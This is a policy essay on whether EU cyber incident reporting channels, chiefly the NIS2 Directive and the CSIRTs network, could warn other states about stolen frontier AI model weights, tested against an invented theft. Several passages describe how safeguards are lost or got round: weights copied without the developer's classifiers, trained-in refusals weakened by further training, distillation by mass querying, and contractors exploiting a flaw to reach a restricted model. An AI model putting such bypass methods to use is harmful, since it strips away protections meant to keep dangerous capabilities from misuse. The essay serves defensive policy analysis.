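# Cross-border cyber incident notification as a model for reporting stolen AI model weights

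## What a weight breach is and what a notice between states could do

Cross-border incident notification means one state telling another about a cyberattack that may affect it. The practice grew out of the emergency teams that universities, companies and governments set up after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, jammed thousands of machines on the early internet in November 1988. States have since added legal reporting duties, agreements among allies, a UN directory of contacts and a few hotlines. The people who run these channels mostly deal with broken networks and stolen data such as customer records and passwords. In the last few years, AI companies and governments have also begun to worry about theft of the weights of advanced AI models. An intruder who copies weights in one country can use them against people in any other, so other countries have an interest in hearing about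 the theft. The question is whether the existing cyber channels could notify them in time and in a form they could use.

### Why nobody can take back a copy

A large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict pieces of text, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The final values are the weights. A report on securing weights by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, uses the word to mean "all learnable parameters derived by training the model". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls them the essence of a model's intelligence and capability. In a common storage format each number takes two bytes, so 500 billion of them fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk.

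Training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves avoid that cost, but they need the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, which RAND thinks they might infer from the weights themselves. They also need computing power, which RAND in 2024 priced at under half a cent for about 750 words of text. That price is an average, though, and a model with one terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to produce any text at all. A government or a well-funded gang can rent those without much trouble, but an amateur probably can't.

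The usual remedies for a break-in do not work for stolen weights. The owner of a stolen password can change it, and the maker of a faulty program can send out a patch, which users install because they want it. Whoever holds stolen weights has no reason to install a patch, and the developer cannot switch off the copy remotely. The copy also lacks many of the developer's safeguards, because they are not part of the weights. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that the company offers the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer of those blocks, only to invited partners. Someone who copied the weights of the public product would therefore have the restricted one too. The refusals that a developer trains into the weights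 are copied with them, but the new holder can weaken those refusals with further training.

This has already happened on a smaller scale. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time "irreversibly leaked". It cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

A stolen model is most dangerous until freely downloadable models can do the same things. RAND accepts that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. ai.rud.is claims that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is already as capable as Mythos 5, but it gives no test results and the claim reads as an aside. But if a downloadable model matches a guarded one in the future, a theft of the guarded one would hardly be worth reporting to another government.

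### Copying, borrowing and imitating

A weight breach is unauthorised access to a model's weights that led, or may have led, to the weights being copied. The definition includes possible copying because investigators often find proof that an intruder reached a file long before they can prove that the intruder copied it to an outside system.

Misuse of a hosted model is a less serious problem than theft of its weights. Most customers never handle the weights; they send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case of such misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which gave them access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access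 within 90 minutes of learning of it, and no weights were lost. A developer can respond this quickly when the model is on its own machines, but it has no equivalent way to contain a copy on someone else's.

Distillation is harder to classify. An imitator asks a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives the second model some of the first one's skill without anyone copying a file. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers such an attack successful if the imitator collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the imitation then does measurably better at risky tasks such as coding, hacking and biology. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal weights because its study covers mimicry as well as theft. For warning other states, it makes more sense to keep distillation separate from weight breaches. Distillation, the subject of a US warning in 2026,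 is gradual, works through customer accounts and usually yields a weaker model, whereas a weight breach hands over the whole model at once.

The two are connected, though. According to the same blog, Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that each legitimate route it closes, through stricter customer checks or defences against distillation, makes outright theft relatively more attractive.

### How well developers guard the weights

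RAND's 2024 report is still the common reference on the theft of model weights, partly because it gave companies and officials a shared scale. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-in. It then described five security levels, each meant to hold off a stronger class of attacker. Level one stops amateurs. Level three should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and level four should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups. Level five is for the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority, and RAND judged in 2024 that reaching it was "currently not possible". The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels, with some thinking level three was enough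 against everybody and others thinking no system would ever seriously hinder the best state attackers.

Two years later, at least one leading developer describes its own position in similar terms. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out ten controls on the weights. Two employees must agree before anyone gets access, only approved software runs on staff devices, and limits on outgoing transfer rates make moving "multi-terabyte" files out slower and more conspicuous. Anthropic designed these controls to defend against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of unknown software flaws, and says that defending against them would take more than it has achieved. In August it repeated the point and added, according to ai.rud.is, that no frontier AI developer meets that bar. (A frontier model is a general-purpose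 model at or near the highest capability of its time.) Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defences, so its claim about them is an informed guess. Its admission about itself is better evidence, since a company has little to gain from making it. However, the August version blacks out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so the published account is incomplete.

AI developers are improving their security, but it is hard to judge from outside how quickly. A later RAND report, on protecting the research ideas behind the models, suggests that most frontier developers might already follow the practices of the lower levels. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy names RAND's fourth level in its recommendations for the industry, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic also planned "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented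 levels of security, and said in April 2026 that it had launched them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic expressly treats such plans as public goals rather than hard commitments. Intruders have also reached weights at companies that only host other people's models, including Fireworks AI in October 2026, as Inc. Russia reported, so it seems prudent to plan how to respond after a theft.

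### Who tells whom, and in what form

A weight breach may be reported in up to three steps. The company tells the authorities of its own state, that state tells other states, and some state, not necessarily the first, tells the public or the people whom the stolen model might harm. People often call all three steps "disclosure", but the senders differ, and so do their reasons for keeping quiet. A company fears lawsuits and embarrassment. A government that has just learned of an intrusion may prefer to watch the intruder for a while, or may not want rivals to know how good the stolen model is. A public warning also alerts the thief. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents at the company, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked whether anyone had disclosed them to "any government body, affected party, or the public". The letter did not mention foreign governments separately,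 although notice between states is the step that matters most here.

In ordinary cyber incidents, the people who take that step usually work in a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Many teams still use the older name, computer emergency response team (CERT). Companies and universities have such teams, and most states have a national one. A national CSIRT takes in reports, helps victims get intruders out, warns others at risk and keeps up working contacts with its counterparts abroad. Its staff are usually technicians, who can often call a colleague in another country without going through a foreign ministry. This makes the channel fast, but the person who answers may not know what a frontier model can do.

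The teams mainly exchange indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an intrusion that others can search for in their own systems, such as the address of the intruder's server, a web domain, or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single byte produces a completely different one. A team that receives indicators searches its logs for them, and a match means that the same intruder has probably been in its systems too. Indicators quickly become outdated because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes and change a malicious file's hash even faster by recompiling it.

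Teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol to let senders limit how far their information spreads. The protocol is a set of colour labels maintained by FIRST, the international association of incident response teams. Information marked RED is for the individual recipients only. AMBER lets them share it on a need-to-know basis within their organisation and with its clients, and a stricter variant excludes the clients. GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community but not publication, and CLEAR sets no limit. The labels have no legal force of their own, but teams follow them because those that don't stop receiving information. Choosing a label for a weight breach would be awkward, because a RED notice to a national CSIRT would protect the victim's secrets but also prevent the CSIRT from warning other AI companies.

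### What a foreign government could do with the news

A government that learns of a weight breach abroad can't undo it, but it can take four useful actions. These require different information, and some require it sooner than others.

A state that receives a notice can hunt for the same intruder. A group that has broken into one developer has quite possibly tried others, or the data centres and suppliers they share. To hunt for it, the recipient needs indicators of compromise and very little else. It doesn't have to know what the intruder took, or even who the victim was, but it needs the indicators within days, before the attacker moves to new servers.

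A state that receives a notice can use it to protect its own developers. The most important detail for this purpose is how the intruder got in. If the intruder bribed an employee, a short description of how the employee was approached might help other developers, but a list of server addresses would not. If the intruder used an unknown flaw in widely used software, the software's maker also needs to be told, and every organisation that runs the program would benefit from a fix.

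Preparing for misuse of the model is the part of responding to a weight breach that differs most from a CSIRT's routine work. The recipient of a notice has to know what the model can do. If it is good at finding software flaws, hospitals and power grids need to patch faster. If it could help somebody make a pathogen, the breach is a matter for health authorities, who don't read CSIRT bulletins. Some evidence suggests that this kind of advance warning has value. Before releasing models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, and The Next Web reports that it found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. But those defenders could use the model itself. A government that learned only that such a model had been stolen would lack the best tool for finding the flaws. The developer may not know enough about the model's abilities either.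 Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal system, "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not yet been through the company's full set of pre-release tests.

Finally, a government can look for the stolen copy. An obvious indicator to circulate is the hash of the weight file, which would identify an unaltered copy. It would miss one that had been compressed or trained a little further, since either step changes the file. Investigators would then need the developer's help to compare a suspect model's answers with those of the original. They could also ask cloud companies about new customers who suddenly rent a lot of processors. The government of the country where the receiving server is located might be able to seize the only stolen copy if it acts before the thief makes another, but this is unlikely to work after a few days.

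There are reasonable arguments for telling nobody, or very few. If the intruder's identity is unknown, the recipients may include the state that sent him. News that a dangerous model is in circulation could prompt other buyers and spies to look for it. A detailed notice also reveals what the victim's defenders can detect. These objections are strong against a full description of the model and its abilities, but much weaker against a bare list of server addresses, which reveals little that the thief doesn't already know. It therefore matters a good deal whether a channel lets the sender share the technical traces widely and the rest with only a few recipients.

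### Five questions and an invented theft

An EU directive, a club of allied agencies and a telephone hotline have little in common on paper. Five questions allow a comparison:

1. What triggers a notice?
2. Who tells whom?
3. How fast?
4. What does the notice contain, and who may see it?
5. What can the recipient do with it?

The answers are easier to test against a definite case, and since nobody has publicly documented a cross-border theft of a frontier model's weights with all the relevant details, the case has to be an invented one. These are the facts of the example breach:

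- A US developer holds the weights of a frontier model that it has not released.
- The weights sit in a rented data centre in Ireland.
- On day 0 an intruder sends a full copy, one terabyte, to a server in a third country.
- On day 10 the developer detects the theft.
- Nobody knows who the intruder is.
- Nobody has seen any harm from the stolen model.

All of this is plausible. Anthropic wrote of its Model 2 that "we do not currently have plans to release this model externally", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). One terabyte is small compared with the multi-terabyte weights that Anthropic describes. Transferring it would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days under a limit of ten megabits per second. Such limits are meant to cause this delay, which helps only if someone is monitoring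 the connection.

Ten days to detection is an optimistic assumption. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before discovery, and that the great majority of the best-resourced state operations its interviewees knew of never became public. If detection took longer, the server addresses would be useless by the time a notice went out, and the notice would mainly help other states prepare for misuse.

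The last two facts make the case difficult. A ransomware victim knows about the attack because screens go dark and the attacker asks for money. Here the data centre runs as before, the original file is still in place, and no customer loses service because the model has no customers. On day 10 the developer has only a record of a very large unauthorised transfer.

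## Incident reporting under the EU's NIS2 Directive

The EU's main law on reporting cyber incidents is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2 because it replaced an earlier directive on network and information security. It requires companies in sectors such as electricity, health and cloud computing to protect their systems and report serious incidents to the authorities of an EU state. Much of its wording concerns services that stop working. No service has stopped working in the example breach, so it is uncertain whether anyone would have to report the theft.

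A directive binds governments, and companies have duties under it only once their government turns it into national law. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to do this, and they may set stricter rules. If a state is late, its authorities can't enforce the Directive against a private company. The rules described below are therefore the minimum that national laws should contain.

### Two tests for a significant incident

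NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Unauthorised copying of weights compromises their confidentiality, so it is an incident. However, companies only have to report significant incidents. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of the company's services or financial loss for the company. It is also significant if it has caused, or could cause, considerable material or non-material damage to other people or organisations.

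The test of damage to others seems to fit a weight breach well. A stolen model could help someone break into hospitals, and the test can be met before that happens. A company that didn't want to report the theft could argue that Article 23 introduces the duty as one to report incidents with "a significant impact on the provision of their services", and that a theft that leaves every service running has no such impact. This argument looks weak, because the same article later states without qualification when an incident counts as significant. The company could also argue that any damage would come from the thief's later misuse of the model and not from the incident. That is harder to dismiss, especially when nobody knows who has the model or what they want it for.

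### From early warning to final report

The deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of a significant incident. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which fills in the details of NIS2 for cloud providers, data centres and other digital companies, treats a company as aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. A company that notices something suspicious, or hears of it from a customer, an authority or a journalist, must assess it promptly, but the regulation sets no limit in hours or days for that initial assessment.

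The company sends an early warning to the national CSIRT or the competent authority (the office that supervises companies under NIS2) within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. Each state chooses which of the two receives reports, and a competent authority must forward them to the CSIRT. Where applicable, the company indicates whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could have an impact across borders. According to the recitals in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, the early warning should contain only what the authorities need to know about the incident and what the company needs to say to get help, and reporting should not take staff away from handling the incident.

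The authority must reply to the early warning, within 24 hours if possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage. The CSIRT must provide further technical support on request. If the incident looks like a crime, the authority also explains how to report it to the police. This help gives the company a practical reason to report early, in addition to its legal duty.

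Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the company sends a fuller notification. This updates the early warning and adds an initial assessment of severity and impact, along with any indicators of compromise the company has found. The authority may then ask for interim reports. A final report is due within one month of the 72-hour notification. It describes the incident in detail, including its likely root cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border impact. If the incident is still ongoing at that point, the company sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of finishing its work on the incident.

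It is hard to say when a weight breach ends. The developer may have removed the intruder and fixed the vulnerability within days, and may consider the incident over, even though most of the danger to others still lies ahead. Article 23 schedules no reports after the final one, so a developer that recognised its stolen model in use six months later would have no scheduled report in which to tell the authority.

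Reporting doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, but this protection doesn't cover any security failures that the report reveals. The authorities must protect the company's security and commercial interests when they inform other affected member states. But they may inform the public after consulting the company, or require the company to do so, if publicity would help to deal with the incident or is otherwise in the public interest.

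### Which companies have to report

Two annexes to NIS2 list 18 sectors and the types of organisation in them. Most of the duties apply to listed organisations that operate in the EU and are at least medium-sized, which in EU terms means roughly 50 employees or more. The list includes cloud and data-centre providers but has no entry for AI developers. An AI developer can still come under the Directive if it fits one of the listed categories.

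The most promising category is cloud computing, which NIS2 defines as a digital service that gives remote, on-demand access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources. Recital 33 includes applications among those resources and software as a service among the types of cloud service. A developer that lets business customers reserve capacity and run models on its servers fits this description fairly well. A company that sells only a chatbot fits it less well. The recital's example of on-demand administration is customers allocating themselves server time or storage without the provider's involvement, and someone who types questions into a chatbot doesn't do that.

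A developer might also be a research organisation under the Directive, which covers organisations whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use, except educational institutions. Recital 36 refers to those that devote "the essential part of their activities" to such work. A laboratory that has not yet launched a product could easily qualify. A large developer with a large research budget and millions of paying subscribers is a more doubtful case, since its classification would depend on whether its main purpose is research or selling.

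The data centre's operator is much easier to classify if it is an outside company. Recital 35 excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. The developer in the example breach rents its space in Ireland. If it moved the weights into its own data centre, NIS2 would no longer clearly cover any company involved, though the theft would be just as dangerous.

### Whether stolen weights count

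The Commission's 2024 regulation replaces the two general tests with more precise criteria for cloud providers, data centres and several other kinds of digital company. The Commission describes these criteria as exhaustive, although member states can add their own. The regulation does not cover research organisations, so a developer classed as one has to use the general tests.

An incident is significant if it has led, or could lead, to the theft of trade secrets. In EU law a trade secret is information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to protect it. The weights of an unreleased frontier model would almost certainly qualify. However, the regulation covers only trade secrets "of the relevant entity", meaning the company that has the duty to report. If the developer itself counts as a cloud provider, the theft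 of its weights is a significant incident, and the developer doesn't have to prove that the intruder copied them. If only the data centre's operator comes under NIS2, this criterion doesn't cover the theft, since the secrets belong to the operator's customer.

The criteria most relevant to the example breach would apply roughly as follows:

| Criterion | Developer, if it counts as a cloud provider | Data-centre operator |
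|---|---|---|
| Direct loss above €500,000, or above 5% of yearly turnover if that is lower | Probably met by the cost of investigators and lawyers | Possibly met if it owes the developer compensation |
| Theft of the company's own trade secrets | Met | Not met |
| Malicious access that could severely disrupt services | Depends on what else the intruder could control | Possibly met if the intruder entered the operator's own systems |
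| Malicious compromise of data "related to the provision of" the service | Doubtful, because no customer uses the model | Doubtful |
| Death or considerable damage to someone's health | Arguable if the model is dangerous enough | Hard to judge without knowing the model |

The biggest uncertainty is what counts as data "related to the provision of" the operator's service. A narrow reading covers only the information the operator needs to run its business, such as system settings and account records. A broad reading also includes whatever customers store. NIS2 defines a data-centre service partly by the storage of data, so it would be odd to treat the stored data as unrelated to the service. The regulation's rule for domain-name services also supports the broad reading. It uses the same phrase but exempts certain errors in the records of fewer than 1,000 domain names, records that the provider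 keeps largely on behalf of others.

The broad reading is awkward, though, because it would make every malicious break-in to a single customer's cloud account a significant incident for the provider, even if the customer had chosen a weak password. It would also make the restriction to the company's own trade secrets almost meaningless for cloud and data-centre providers. And it is hard to justify for an operator that rents out space, power and a network connection for its customers' own machines and never handles their files. A cautious operator would probably report anyway, but one whose customer has asked for secrecy could make a reasonable case for not reporting.

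The financial criterion may therefore cover weight theft more reliably than the criteria about data. The Commission counts outside investigators, lawyers, overtime, lost revenue and customer compensation as direct losses, but excludes fines, insurance premiums and later security improvements. Whether a data centre must report a stolen frontier model to the government could, oddly, depend on how much compensation its contract promises.

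The Commission illustrates the health criterion with hospitals that lose a service and with leaked or altered data that affects someone's health. One could argue that the criterion also covers the theft of a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, because the theft is capable of causing deaths, but this is unlike the Commission's examples. The Commission also says that companies need not gather additional information they have no access to in order to judge the risk, so a data-centre operator that knows nothing about its customer's model does not have to find out.

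### Which state gets the report

Most companies report incidents in the member state where they are established. Cloud and data-centre providers often work in many states, so Article 26 assigns each of them to one state for the whole EU, the one where the company mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. If it takes them outside the EU, or if nobody can determine where it takes them, the state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations is responsible. If that is also unclear, responsibility falls to the member state where the company has the most employees.

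A US cloud provider that serves EU customers but has no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the member states where it offers services. It then comes under that state's jurisdiction. If it fails to appoint one, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it. Article 26 has no equivalent rule for research organisations, so a US laboratory that fits only that category would fall outside the directive unless it had an EU establishment. A small sales office in Dublin would be unlikely to count as an organisation devoted to research.

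A theft may therefore be reported in a different country from the one where it happened. A data-centre operator that takes its security decisions in Amsterdam would report a theft in Ireland to the Dutch authorities, and the Irish authorities would have to hear about it from them.

### What the official statistics can reveal

Under NIS2, each state's single point of contact, the office that handles cross-border liaison, sends anonymised totals of reported incidents, threats and near misses every three months to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA reports its findings every six months to the member states' NIS2 cooperation group and the network of CSIRTs. Article 23 does not require anyone to publish the figures.

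Anonymised totals of incident reports don't show how many companies fail to report. They leave out companies that decide their incident is below the threshold and companies that haven't noticed an intruder. The rate of under-reporting under NIS2 has not been established. The totals would also probably not distinguish the theft of a frontier model's weights from the theft of a customer list.

In the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden called incident reporting a significant burden for small and medium-sized companies and asked for harmonised definitions and better-aligned deadlines and forms. This is reasonable evidence that the duty is cumbersome, but not that companies ignore it.

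### The Cyber Resilience Act platform

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. An actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw that reliable evidence shows someone has used in an attack. The makers file their reports on a single platform that ENISA runs.

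ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026, version of 15 October) describes how the platform works. The deadlines of 24 and 72 hours resemble those of NIS2. The final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident, and 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw. The manufacturer files once, with a CSIRT that it selects mainly by where in the EU it makes its security decisions. A manufacturer outside the EU goes down a list, starting with the state where its authorised representative covers the most products and ending with the state where it has the most users. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time as the CSIRT. The CSIRT then passes it without delay to its counterparts in the other states where the product is available.

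A report about a flaw that attackers are already using could help other attackers if it leaked. The Act therefore allows the receiving CSIRT to delay or withhold a report from other states in "particularly exceptional circumstances", including at the manufacturer's request. The manufacturer can mark its 72-hour notification accordingly if at least one of the Act's conditions is met. ENISA then gets only part of the information until the CSIRT releases the rest. In December 2025 the Commission adopted detailed rules on when CSIRTs may use this power.

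This arrangement would suit weight breaches in some respects, because it lets the authorities learn quickly that something serious has happened while keeping the most dangerous details to a small group. But the platform is for products on the EU market, and the weights in the example breach belong to a model that the developer has not released. The platform would apply if the intruder got in through an unknown flaw in someone else's software. The maker of that software would have to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning that it had been exploited, and CSIRTs across the EU could start warning other users. The maker would not have to mention that the attacker stole a frontier model.

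It is too early to judge how well the platform works. It launched without an automated connection for companies' own systems, so staff have to fill in forms by hand, and voluntary reporting will be added in a later phase. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, noted shortly before the launch that the Act's fines seem to apply only from December 2027. If that is right, companies will face no fines under the Act for late reports for more than a year after the launch.

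### The plan for a single EU entry point

A company that suffers a serious attack may have to report it under NIS2, the EU's data-protection law and, if it is a bank, a separate law for the financial sector. In 2025 the Commission proposed that companies report once, through a single entry point. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sums up the principle as "report once, share many". The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws.

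The law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal would not change what triggers a NIS2 report, what it must contain or when it is due. ENISA would operate the portal, which would forward each report to the right national authority. A breach of model weights that does not have to be reported today would therefore still not have to be reported.

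The six governments that wrote the March 2026 paper opposed even this change. They argued that companies trust their national CSIRTs, that reporting goes together with getting help, and that most companies work in only one or a few member states. They also warned that a single store of incident reports from 27 states would endanger national security if intruders got into it. This last objection is particularly strong for weight breaches, because reports on how intruders had reached frontier models would be very valuable to anyone planning another theft.

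Their view has largely prevailed among the member states. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* described a draft with national entry points and ENISA guidelines on harmonising reports. On 21 October 2026, the governments agreed their common position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, each state would have its own entry point, the EU would add an information point, and arrangements for cross-border incidents would be clearer.

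None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed on their position. The Council also wants to give companies 96 hours to report breaches of personal data, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). That deadline would matter for a theft of model weights only if the intruder also took personal data.

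### The example breach under NIS2

On day 10 the US developer finds that one terabyte of data has left its rented servers in Ireland. Whether it must report this under NIS2 depends on what else it does in the EU. If it sells businesses there flexible access to its older models, it probably counts as a cloud provider. If it offers only a chatbot, its status as a cloud provider is doubtful. If it offers nothing in the EU and has no research establishment there, NIS2 does not require it to report, though it may still have to notify the EU's AI Office under other rules.

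If the developer does count as a cloud provider, the theft meets the criterion for trade secrets and probably the one for financial loss. The developer could still object that the stolen model is not part of any service it sells, but that would carry considerable legal risk. It also has to decide when it became aware of the theft. If it is reasonably certain on day 10, the early warning is due on day 11, and the authority should reply by day 12 if possible. The fuller notification is due on day 13 and the final report around day 43. If the developer first spends a week working out what was in the transfer, every deadline falls a week later. An authority might struggle to prove that the assessment took too long.

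In the early warning, the developer would presumably say that it suspects a malicious act. The question about cross-border impact is harder to answer. The weights went from Ireland to a server in a third country and could harm people anywhere, but no particular member state has a victim. An honest developer would answer that a cross-border impact is possible, but it couldn't say which states the authorities should warn.

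The report on day 13 should contain the receiving server's address, if the developer has it, and other technical traces. By then the address is almost two weeks old. The developer must also assess the incident's severity, but Article 23 doesn't specifically require it to describe what the model can do. It could truthfully write that an intruder copied a confidential file and that no service was affected. The CSIRT could use such a report to hunt for the same intruder, but would have no reason to alert hospitals or health authorities.

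If NIS2 does not cover the developer, reporting under the directive depends on the data centre's operator, which may not know about the theft. The Commission expects covered companies to monitor their networks for abnormal outgoing traffic, but a one-terabyte transfer might not stand out where many customers move large files. NIS2 does not require the developer to tell the operator about the theft, although their contract may. Once the operator learns of the breach, it must assess it, decide whether a customer's weights count as data related to its service, and report in the state where it makes its own security decisions.

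The developer could avoid most of these difficulties by reporting voluntarily. Article 30 of the Directive lets organisations send reports to a CSIRT even if NIS2 does not cover them. The developer is also the only party that can explain what the stolen model can do, since the operator could report only that someone had taken a copy of a customer's very large file.

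## How EU states pass incident information to one another

After a company reports an incident under NIS2, national officials decide which other governments to tell. They must share some reports, may share most of the others, and can withhold information for national security reasons. This works best when an incident has victims in identifiable countries. A theft of model weights may have no victim except the developer for months, so officials have to decide whom to warn based on harm that nobody has seen yet.

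### Which states count as affected

NIS2 requires a member state's single point of contact, CSIRT or competent authority to inform "the other affected Member States and ENISA" of a significant incident "where appropriate", and in particular if the incident involves more than one member state. They must do this without undue delay but have no deadline in hours, unlike the company reporting the incident. The notice must contain the same type of information as the company's report, so once the company has filed its 72-hour notification, other states should get an assessment of severity and any indicators of compromise.

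The single point of contact mostly forwards documents. The CSIRT must tell it about incoming reports. If the CSIRT or the competent authority asks, the contact point sends the company's notification to its counterparts in the other affected states. Authorities handle voluntary reports in the same way, although they may deal with mandatory ones first. A developer outside the scope of NIS2 can therefore still start the process by reporting voluntarily.

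The directive does not define "affected". After an attack on a payment company, an authority can list the states where services failed or customers lost money. After a weight breach, it could reasonably count only the states whose companies or computers the intruder reached, which in the example breach may mean Ireland alone. It could also argue that all 27 member states are affected because the stolen model endangers people in each of them. The text gives this wider reading some support, because an incident can be significant if it is merely capable of harming others. But a state that might suffer harm later isn't affected in the ordinary sense of the word, and "where appropriate" gives the authority further discretion, so an authority that told nobody at first would probably not be breaking the law.

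An authority that does inform other states should pass on only what is relevant and proportionate, because it also has to protect the company. Leaving out the victim's name, which a team hunting for an intruder doesn't need, is often enough. But so few companies train frontier models that if a notice mentioned an unreleased one stolen from rented servers in Ireland, a well-informed reader could guess the developer. A careful official might write "confidential customer data" instead, and so omit that a model was stolen, the one fact that would make another government take the theft seriously.

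### The exception for national security

Article 2 of NIS2 lets states withhold information if disclosing it would be contrary to the essential interests of their national security, public security or defence. The EU treaties contain a similar rule.

The Irish government may have security grounds for withholding information about a theft, even though a US developer's commercial loss is not in itself an Irish security interest. It may have learned about the theft from a foreign intelligence agency that asked for secrecy, or it may be watching the server that received the weights. A government whose armed forces use the developer's models would have an even stronger case for withholding information. At least one of these reasons could plausibly apply to most thefts of a frontier model.

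The exception covers pieces of information, though, not whole incidents. A government that can't reveal how it identified an intruder may still be able to send other states the server address the company reported. The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in cases about surveillance, that a government doesn't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But other governments can hardly challenge a decision to withhold a notice if they don't know there was anything to report.

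Some evidence suggests that security rules obstruct sharing in practice. In September 2026 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, published a critical report on the EU's response to serious cyber incidents. According to Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026), the auditors found that national security laws restrict what states can share, which makes it harder for the EU's networks to detect threats early.

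### The network of national teams

The CSIRTs network links the member states' appointed teams with CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. The Commission attends as an observer, and ENISA runs the secretariat and helps coordinate incident response on request. *The EU CSIRTs Network*, by France's national team, CERT-FR, states that the members hold three plenary meetings a year and have several modes of cooperation for building a common picture of an incident or vulnerability.

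The network's tasks under NIS2 include exchanging information about incidents, near misses, threats and vulnerabilities, working to make members' information-sharing protocols compatible, and helping states with cross-border incidents. A team whose country may be affected by an incident can ask the others to discuss it, and a team can request a coordinated response to an incident in its own country. But a team can't ask about a weight breach it has never heard of, so it depends on the team that received the report to share it.

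That team has wide discretion. The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) describes the regular exchange of information in the network as voluntary. The duty to inform affected states still applies, but it covers much less than the teams could usefully share.

Voluntary exchange can work well when everyone gains from it. In December 2021, security teams learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of products used to record activity. An attacker could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. A fix was available almost at once, but many organisations didn't know which of their products contained Log4j. Within days the Dutch national cyber security centre opened a public list of affected products and fixes, and contributors from other countries added to it. An administrator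 in Portugal could then look up a product and update it without waiting for the Portuguese team to repeat the research.

### From technicians to ministers

NIS2 established EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, for incidents too serious for technicians to handle alone. It brings together the national authorities that manage cyber crises. Its members assess the consequences of an incident, propose ways to limit the damage and advise political leaders. The 2025 blueprint sets out how information should move between the two networks and up to ministers, but it is a recommendation that governments have no legal duty to follow. CERT-EU's *EU cyber crisis management 2.0* calls the whole arrangement "fairly complicated and possibly overwhelming to the non-initiate".

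| Level | Who takes part | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | National CSIRTs and CERT-EU, in the CSIRTs network | Analyse traces of the attack, look for its cause and combine national reports for EU-CyCLONe |
| Operational | National crisis authorities, in EU-CyCLONe | Assess the consequences, propose countermeasures and brief the Council |
| Political | National governments, in the Council | Coordinate the overall response and decide on diplomatic measures |

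The process starts when a national team or crisis authority notices a significant incident and tells one of the networks about it. The Council of the European Union encourages this sharing but does not require it. The CSIRTs network then advises EU-CyCLONe on whether the incident could be large-scale. Each network decides for itself whether to activate its crisis procedures.

At the political level, the member state holding the Council's rotating presidency can open a monitoring page on a shared web platform, where governments and EU institutions exchange information about a possible crisis. If the situation worsens, the presidency can have the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service produce regular situation reports. In a full activation, it also convenes meetings to coordinate the response.

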